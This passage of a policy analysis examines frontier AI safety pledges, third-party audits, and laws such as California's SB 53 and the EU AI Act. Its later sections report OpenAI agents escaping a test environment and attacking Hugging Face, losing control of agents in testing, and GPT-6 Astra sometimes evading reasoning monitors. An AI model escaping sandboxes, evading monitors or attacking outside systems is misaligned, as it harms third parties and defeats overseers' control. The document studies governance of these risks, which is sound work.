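The number of original signatories that had published rose from three to ten, which looks like a success for the pledge. Four competitors, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the pledge's deadline.

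The deadline could have affected when companies published their frameworks but not whether they did. A company that already planned to write a framework had little to lose by signing, so the signatories may have been the companies most likely to publish one anyway. Lawmakers in the EU and California were also working on rules for frontier models during those months, which gave companies another reason to have a framework ready. Each new framework also made the next one easier to write, because companies could copy from their competitors. Magic and Nvidia may have had frameworks before they signed.

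A comparison with companies that did not sign would help, but the available cases are few and give mixed results. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Only Z.ai had signed the Seoul Commitments, so signing made no visible difference among these three.

The White House scores also don't separate the effect of the pledge from the effect of company size. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and early signatories tended to score better than late ones. These companies may have taken the pledge more seriously, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write policies and more models to report on. They would probably have scored well without any pledge.

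Publishing a document also takes little effort. Better evidence would be a company accepting a commercial disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided, but companies have retreated from the most demanding promise, which is to pause on their own. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned that pledge. The same companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, which suggests that law was at least as strong an influence as the pledges. A written threshold did prompt OpenAI to spend money on extra safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence that frameworks can work, but not that the Seoul Commitments produced them, because OpenAI had its framework before Seoul.

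To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to know what a company did before it signed and what similar companies did without signing. Suppose the biology company increased outside testing from 10 days per model to 30 after it signed, while a rival that didn't sign went from 10 days to 25. The pledge could then explain about five of the 20 extra days, because the rival's increase suggests that the other 15 would have happened anyway. (The figures are invented, and a single rival would be a poor comparison.)

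No pledge requires companies to publish figures like these. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each promise and whether they changed anything because of it. The report would still come from the company, but testers could contradict a specific claim such as "we doubled outside testing after signing."

### Evidence from employees

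Employees often know whether a company followed its framework. They may have been responsible for a test that was skipped, or attended the meeting where executives decided to go ahead with the release. Internal emails can also provide clear evidence that even a long system card lacks.

Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the emails, executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. None of the five studies could have found this in published frameworks, and Wang and colleagues would have had to exclude it as a leak.

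Evidence from employees emerges by chance. An employee may see only part of a decision, and those who speak up may be unusually angry or brave. The absence of complaints is also hard to interpret, especially where staff have reason to fear the consequences of speaking up. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. The institute also urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

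Staff silence is stronger evidence that a company kept its pledge if the company makes it easy to report a breach. The biology company could let employees report breaches of the framework directly to an outside auditor, promise in writing not to use confidentiality agreements against those who do, and publish the number of reports each year. Three reports in a year might then worry readers less than none, because they would show that employees use the channel.

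### What an audit could add

Third-party audits are meant to provide evidence from inside a company more regularly. Companies already arrange for outsiders to test what their models can do. An auditor instead checks whether the company did what it claims, including whether it ran the tests it promised, acted on the results and recorded who approved the release.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes such audits. It thinks auditors should use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. It also thinks audits should cover the whole organisation, including models used internally, the protection of secrets and how the company makes safety decisions. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell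 how thorough an audit was.

With this kind of access, an auditor could answer several questions about the biology company that outsiders can't:

- Did the laboratory trial use the final version of the model?
- Did anyone change the threshold after seeing the score?
- How many staff can copy the weights, and do they all need to?
- Did a safety employee object to the release, and what happened next?

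Access alone does not make an audit informative. If the framework only promises "appropriate" testing, an auditor can confirm that testing took place but not that it was enough. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. Developers also usually set the terms of access. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations of its models will create meaningful oversight.

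### The audit terms of the Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026 made outside audits part of a pledge by six leading American companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises its terms. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

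1. **Internal controls** that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
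4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

| Question | What the terms provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Each company finds its own | Qualifications, conflicts of interest, who can dismiss the auditor |
| What does the auditor assess? | Whether the controls operate as intended | Whether the company intended enough |
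| Who receives the findings? | The board committee | Whether the government or outside researchers see them |
| What does the company publish? | No layer requires publication | Everything |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | Whether a release has to wait |

An audit of whether a control operates "as intended" does not test whether the control is strong enough. If the biology company designed its filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and the auditor confirms that it does, the report is favourable. But if the company's risk threshold requires a filter that stops 95%, the model is still too dangerous. The Joint Commitment has no risk thresholds and does not require the auditor to check a model against the company's own.

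According to the declaration, the four layers will give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, but the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. Customers will know that an audit exists, but not whether it found, for example, that the biology filter failed.

The companies agreed deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments from a White House statement:

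| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
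| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The roadmap is the only item that the pledge's wording requires to be public. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still meet the deadline for hiring one. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. The White House statement names SpaceX where the September document names xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, so anyone checking compliance should find out which company's board is supposed to appoint the committee.

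Londono considers the Joint Commitment a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed it, told reporters it was "a start", according to Duball. The Joint Commitment goes further than the Seoul Commitments in one respect. The six companies have promised to bring in an auditor, whereas a Seoul signatory could say that outsiders play no part in checking its adherence.

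### The comparison with financial auditing

Two commentators from the auditing business argue that the Joint Commitment needs rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same pledge with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, adds that credible rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

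Both have a commercial interest, since Desai's firm sells AI assurance and strict entry rules would favour established firms. The argument is still sound. If one auditor wants six weeks and full access to the biology company, and another offers a favourable report after five days, the company can hire the second and keep its promise.

Desai points out that auditors of company accounts have had decades to develop standards of competence, independence and quality control. In the United States, listed companies choose and pay their auditors too, so payment by the client alone does not make an audit worthless. But accounting standards define what the auditor checks, companies publish their audited accounts with the auditor's opinion, and a public oversight board inspects the auditing firms. The Joint Commitment includes a committee of independent directors, as this system does, but none of these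 three protections.

Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the oversight board for financial auditors. AI auditors face the same conflict of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their work to independent review.

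The comparison with financial auditing has limits. Accountants check past transactions against settled rules, and a sum of money is the same whoever counts it. No equally settled rule exists for deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon. Last year's accounts also don't change during an audit, but a frontier model may. Desai welcomes a new service that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly checks are frequent for most businesses, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later, so a quarterly check could miss a whole model. Audits of a frontier developer would have to be timed to its releases.

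### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Wang and colleagues accept that a description of how a company protects its weights, or how it looks for disloyal employees, could help a thief. A company may also lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government or a competitor. Each additional auditor with deep access could also leak the weights or the biology tests. President Trump has objected on more practical grounds, saying that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

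These reasons justify withholding details, but not the conclusion. In the White House commitments, companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, run an insider threat detection programme and store the weights in a secure environment. An auditor could answer yes or no on whether each promise was kept, and a thief would learn almost nothing from the answers. Wang and colleagues likewise think that companies can probably disclose somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

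Complexity is a reason to choose competent auditors, and companies already give outside testers access to unreleased models. Leaks are a more serious concern. The biology company could reduce the risk by having auditors work on its premises and computers, and by letting them take their notes away only after a check for dangerous information. The company should not be able to use that check to remove criticism, so a third party, such as a government institute, could settle disputes about what is dangerous.

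The biology company might then publish a statement like this, with invented figures:

> Three independent directors chose our auditor, which has done no other work for us and earns 4% of its income from this audit. Between 1 and 28 June it examined the biology model without its safeguards, the records of our laboratory trial and the minutes of the release decision. It did not examine our protection against theft. It found that we followed ten of the twelve applicable rules in our framework and broke one by testing only two of the model's three modes. It could not judge the twelfth because we had not kept the logs. We have since tested the third mode, and the result was below our threshold. We have not published the test questions, but the auditor has seen them. The auditor approved this summary.

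Nothing in the statement would help someone make a pathogen. A reader could still ask why the company left theft out of the audit, why it failed to keep the logs, and whether it released the model before it tested the third mode.

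## How laws turn the pledges into duties

A company may lose some trust for breaking a voluntary pledge, but it can face a fine or a court order for breaking a law. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws covering parts of the pledges, mainly the safety framework and the report on each model. None of these laws sets a fixed level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, so companies still choose their own thresholds.

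### The three laws compared

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's more closely. The EU has the binding AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can sign to show how they comply with the act.

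| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California |
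| Risk covered | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Modelled on California's definition |
| What the company publishes | Under the code, summaries where necessary | Its framework and a report on each new model | Its framework |
| What it sends to a regulator | Under the code, its full framework and model reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
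| Main deadlines | Model report by the time the model goes on the market | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The thresholds for computing power differ by a factor of ten. If a model took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model. In California, developers must also count the computing power used for later fine-tuning, so a model that starts below the threshold can later cross it.

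The penalties differ even more. If the biology company had a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

#### Catastrophic risk in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the levels in the table. The definition covers only three ways a model could contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

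This definition sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its likelihood. The biology company might consider a one in a million chance of an attack immaterial, and the definition wouldn't settle the matter if a critic disagreed. The definition also excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. Risk from information available elsewhere only from a rival's model still counts, which makes the rule stricter than the "uniquely" test in Meta's threshold.

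The definition's wording on cyberattacks leaves a gap because it appears to exclude attacks in which a person oversees the model throughout. An example would be a criminal directing a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network that kills 60 patients.

#### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's definition is broader and harder to test. It defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

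The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's definition does not cover harmful manipulation, which includes interference in elections. Signatories must also write down what would make a risk acceptable and go ahead only if the model meets that standard. Paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments is similar, but under the code a regulator can ask to see the reasoning.

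### How SB 53 binds a company to its own rules

California's lawmakers did not write safety standards. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received before the final vote. The law instead makes a company's own framework enforceable. For the biology company, it would work like this:

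1. The company writes a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. They include thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.
2. It publishes the framework and must then follow it.
3. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, or earlier, it publishes a report. The report summarises the catastrophic risk assessments it made under the framework, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A system card with this information is enough.
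4. If the company breaks its framework or fails to publish a proper report, the state attorney general can sue it. Nobody else can sue for these penalties.

The company can black out trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

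The publication deadline is a clear improvement on the pledges. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party for use, so the label "experimental", which postponed the report for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would not by itself postpone a report under the deadline. An exception covers access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company could claim this exception for a public trial, but the argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for their own work.

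Updates remain a problem because each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Google could therefore still argue that a much stronger Deep Think mode did not need one.

#### What a company can still do

SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The biology company could write in its framework that its chief executive will weigh the benefits against the risks when a model crosses its threshold. It could then release such a model after a short discussion and still have followed its framework. If it had promised to withhold such a model, the same release would violate SB 53.

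The company can also weaken its commitment before releasing a model. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. It might loosen its threshold on 1 June, release the model under the new threshold on 10 June and publish the change on 1 July. A strict reader could argue that the company must follow its published framework, not an unpublished revision. The law does not settle which version applies, so a court might have to decide.

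The rules on internal use give the government more information than they give the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The office should therefore know about a dangerous internal model months before release. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether the company assessed the model properly.

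Incident reports cover less than their name suggests. A stolen model or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Catastrophic harm also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and copies its files may meet none of these conditions.

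Some of these gaps result from lobbying. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The audits would have helped most in judging whether a company had followed its framework. Without them, the attorney general has to rely on whistleblowers, subpoenas and what the company publishes.

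The whistleblower rules partly make up for this. A company may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. From 1 January 2027, the state will publish yearly anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports (The National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

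### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most detailed public argument about whether a company has broken SB 53 concerns three OpenAI releases. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times that year. The complaint is a good test of the law because the main documents are public.

On 28 May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The document covers the same four risks as the EU code because it serves both laws. It describes tiers from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous, for each risk except harmful manipulation.

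*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models do not mention the tiers or have sections on the four risks. The Midas Project therefore thinks that OpenAI did not follow the rules it set for itself. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that companies may choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

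#### Whether a reader can work out the tiers

OpenAI rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and some of those ratings translate easily into the tiers because the wording is similar. The middle tier for weapons is worded almost the same as the framework's "High" threshold for help to novices, and the top tier matches "Critical".

| Risk in the new framework | Rating in GPT-6 Astra's card | Likely tier |
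|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical | 3 |
| Biological weapons | High, not Critical | 2 |
| Loss of control | No equivalent rating | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | No equivalent rating | The framework has no tiers |

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the complaint is therefore mostly about wording. OpenAI told readers how dangerous it thought Astra was, but used different terms from those in its legal framework. It could have fixed this by adding a short table to the card.

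The missing assessment of loss of control is more serious. At Tier 2, a model can carry out complex tasks about as well as an expert and "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring when told to try. Readers could disagree about whether that is close to Tier 2, because the evasion was not reliable. OpenAI included plenty of evidence on the question in its card but did not state a conclusion.

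In its framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made this estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by release, and the omission would be a violation. If it did not make the estimate, it appears to have broken its own framework, which would also be a violation.

#### OpenAI's possible defences

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new framework explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two similarly when it published the new framework in May. That relationship explains why the cards use the older ratings, but OpenAI's explanation does not show where a reader can find the assessment of loss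 of control.

OpenAI has better defences in the framework itself. It promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls the tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. It also doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI could argue that the test results scattered through Astra's card amount to a summary, since SB 53 does not prescribe a format.

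These defences probably excuse the missing labels, but they are weaker for the assessment itself. A company can't easily argue that it was impracticable to assess a model for loss of control when it had paused work on that model and several outside testers had examined its behaviour. OpenAI could still win in court if a judge accepts that the evidence in the card is enough.

A win for the Midas Project's side might not change much. The framework does not assign specific safeguards to each tier, although Forlini writes that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each one. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and decides for itself what level of remaining risk is acceptable. If it had placed Astra in Tier 2 or even Tier 3 for loss of control, the framework would not have required it to do anything specific.

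The possible fines are also small relative to the companies' size. The law does not explain how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted once, or $12 million if each missing risk category counted separately. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation earlier in the year at $730 billion. Anthropic was reportedly approaching yearly revenue of $20 billion at the time, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

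### What California's attorney general has done

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI over its testing. In August 2026 his office announced a formal investigation of an incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. It served the company with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission may also be stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to reports mentioned in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

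California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

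The caption of the state's complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same two claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it misled users and the public about its testing. The state's introduction to the case does not mention the missing risk tiers. The suit is therefore neither a ruling nor an official opinion on the Midas Project's complaint.

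The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm and give up profits, but the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53 also fits this incident poorly, because OpenAI's framework applies mainly to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. Stanciuc reports fines of $2,500 per violation under the older laws, so the state would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. It could reach that number if the court counts each misled user separately.

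The state also alleges in its suit that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested models securely while failing to comply with its own internal policies. If a court agrees that this was misleading, a company could be liable for breaking a voluntary promise that is not in its SB 53 framework. OpenAI disputes the case, and no court had ruled on it by early December.

The state has also struggled to get evidence. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general can't get a full list of incidents by subpoena, outsiders have little hope of checking a framework that covers internal testing. Anthropic may face similar questions, since Bonta said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

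### Whether legal duties reward thin documents

Anthropic's detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

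The charge is that SB 53 encourages this. The law punishes a company for breaking its framework but sets almost no minimum for what the framework must promise. Suppose the biology company is choosing between two rules:

Under Rule A, we will not release a model if graduates who use it complete at least 1.5 times as many laboratory tasks as graduates without AI, unless outside biologists approve. Under Rule B, we will assess biological risk using appropriate methods and apply appropriate safeguards.

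If the company adopts Rule A and then misses a test, it could owe $1 million, whereas Rule B seems almost impossible to break. A lawyer whose job is to limit the company's liability will recommend Rule B, even if the company's scientists intend to follow Rule A.

OpenAI's conduct fits the same pattern. Three months after the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the terms of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Under the new document, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life and OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to do either, so the company can't breach it. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to escape the earlier wording, since it also needed a document for the EU.

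Keeping the documents separate also serves a reasonable purpose. Anthropic revises its voluntary policy often, and its staff may be more willing to try a demanding new rule if a mistake is not automatically a legal violation. If California had forced Anthropic to submit the longer policy, the company might have removed its best parts. Submitting it also would not have saved the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, because SB 53 would have allowed the same change if the company published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

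A developer that moves a promise into a voluntary document still faces some legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If the biology company announced Rule A on its website while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue even though only Rule B was in the legal framework. The state would have to show that the statement was materially misleading and that the good-faith exception did not apply, which is harder than showing that a company skipped a required test.

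#### Dean Ball's defence of flexible rules

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who advised the Trump White House in 2025, has argued that the law's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength. In Gallagher's summary, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead.

The record of numerical limits supports Ball's view. If a legislature had written xAI's draft limit on the virology test into law, it would have had to ban nearly every new model within a year or rush through an amendment. Lawmakers also meet too rarely to replace tests as models learn the answers.

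But Ball's argument about who should write technical standards doesn't address the problem with Rule B, which is that it contains no standard. A law could require every company's framework to include a threshold that an outsider can check and to name the safeguards that apply when a model crosses it. It could also require companies to give 60 days' notice before loosening their frameworks. The company would still choose the test and the number. Such a law would have prevented most of the argument over OpenAI's tiers, and legislators would not have needed to understand virology to write it.

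Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards and suggests borrowing from accounting. In the United States, an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules under the oversight of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar arrangement for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Developers may prefer the most lenient body, so the government would need to withdraw licences from bodies that approve unsafe models. No such institution exists for frontier AI yet.

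### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before then. The Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. Since that date it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

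The code's early signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers frameworks and model reports. Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks. Companies can join later, and the Commission keeps a current list of signatories.

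OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a signatory can apply the code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the code's test, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. Because new models arrive every two or three months, the last exception could excuse OpenAI from many updates, even though customers may keep using the older model.

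Outsiders can see less of the EU process than of California's. The AI Office receives the full reports, but the public may get only summaries. The office can also ask a company for information, or persuade it to add a safeguard, without announcing it. A lack of public fines in the first months is therefore poor evidence of whether companies are complying or whether the office is doing its job. A published decision would be useful evidence, as would a list of the reports the office has received and the number it has sent back for more work.

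### Federal access before release in the United States

No US federal law requires safety frameworks or risk assessments for frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has acted as if one existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

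The administration has not published the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration would not release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders can't tell what the government tests for, what result would lead it to object, or whether it treats all companies alike. A secret standard can still stop a dangerous release, and officials have good reason to hide the details of weapons-related tests. But outsiders can't judge whether a developer met the standard, and a government could use it to punish a company for unrelated reasons.

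Gallagher reports that the White House recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress followed the recommendation as written, American developers might no longer be legally required to publish a report at release, although those selling in Europe would still have to meet EU requirements.

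### Proposals for mandatory assessment

Some of the companies have asked for stricter laws. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, having lobbied against the original bill a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. These changes would fill a gap, since the law's duties on internal use mostly require developers to describe and summarise risks.

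In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The law would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

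| | SB 53 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the risk is too high? | The company | The government could overrule the company on training |
| Who tests the model? | The company, with outsiders if its framework provides for them | The company and outside testers |
| When could someone intervene? | After a violation | Before or during risky training |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, in this case by imposing costs that established developers can afford and new ones can't. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about OpenAI's request. He said that safety teams, monitoring technology and review committees all slow development, and could form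 a "moat" around the largest companies.

The objection is a serious one, because Anthropic and OpenAI would help shape rules that their future competitors must follow. But a rule can benefit large companies and still prevent a disaster, and Kimura accepts that such protections may be needed. Lawmakers can also reduce the large companies' advantage. SB 53 already exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, and a federal law could do the same or pay for smaller companies' tests. Exemptions carry a risk, though, since a small company's model could be just as good at biology as a large one's.

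The waiting period would hold back the leading companies most. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra had counted as "much stronger" than its predecessor, a 90-day wait would have prevented OpenAI from using it to build GPT-6.2 Astra. The waiting period's effect would depend on who defines "much stronger". If each company wrote its own definition, as it writes its own framework under SB 53, few models would qualify.
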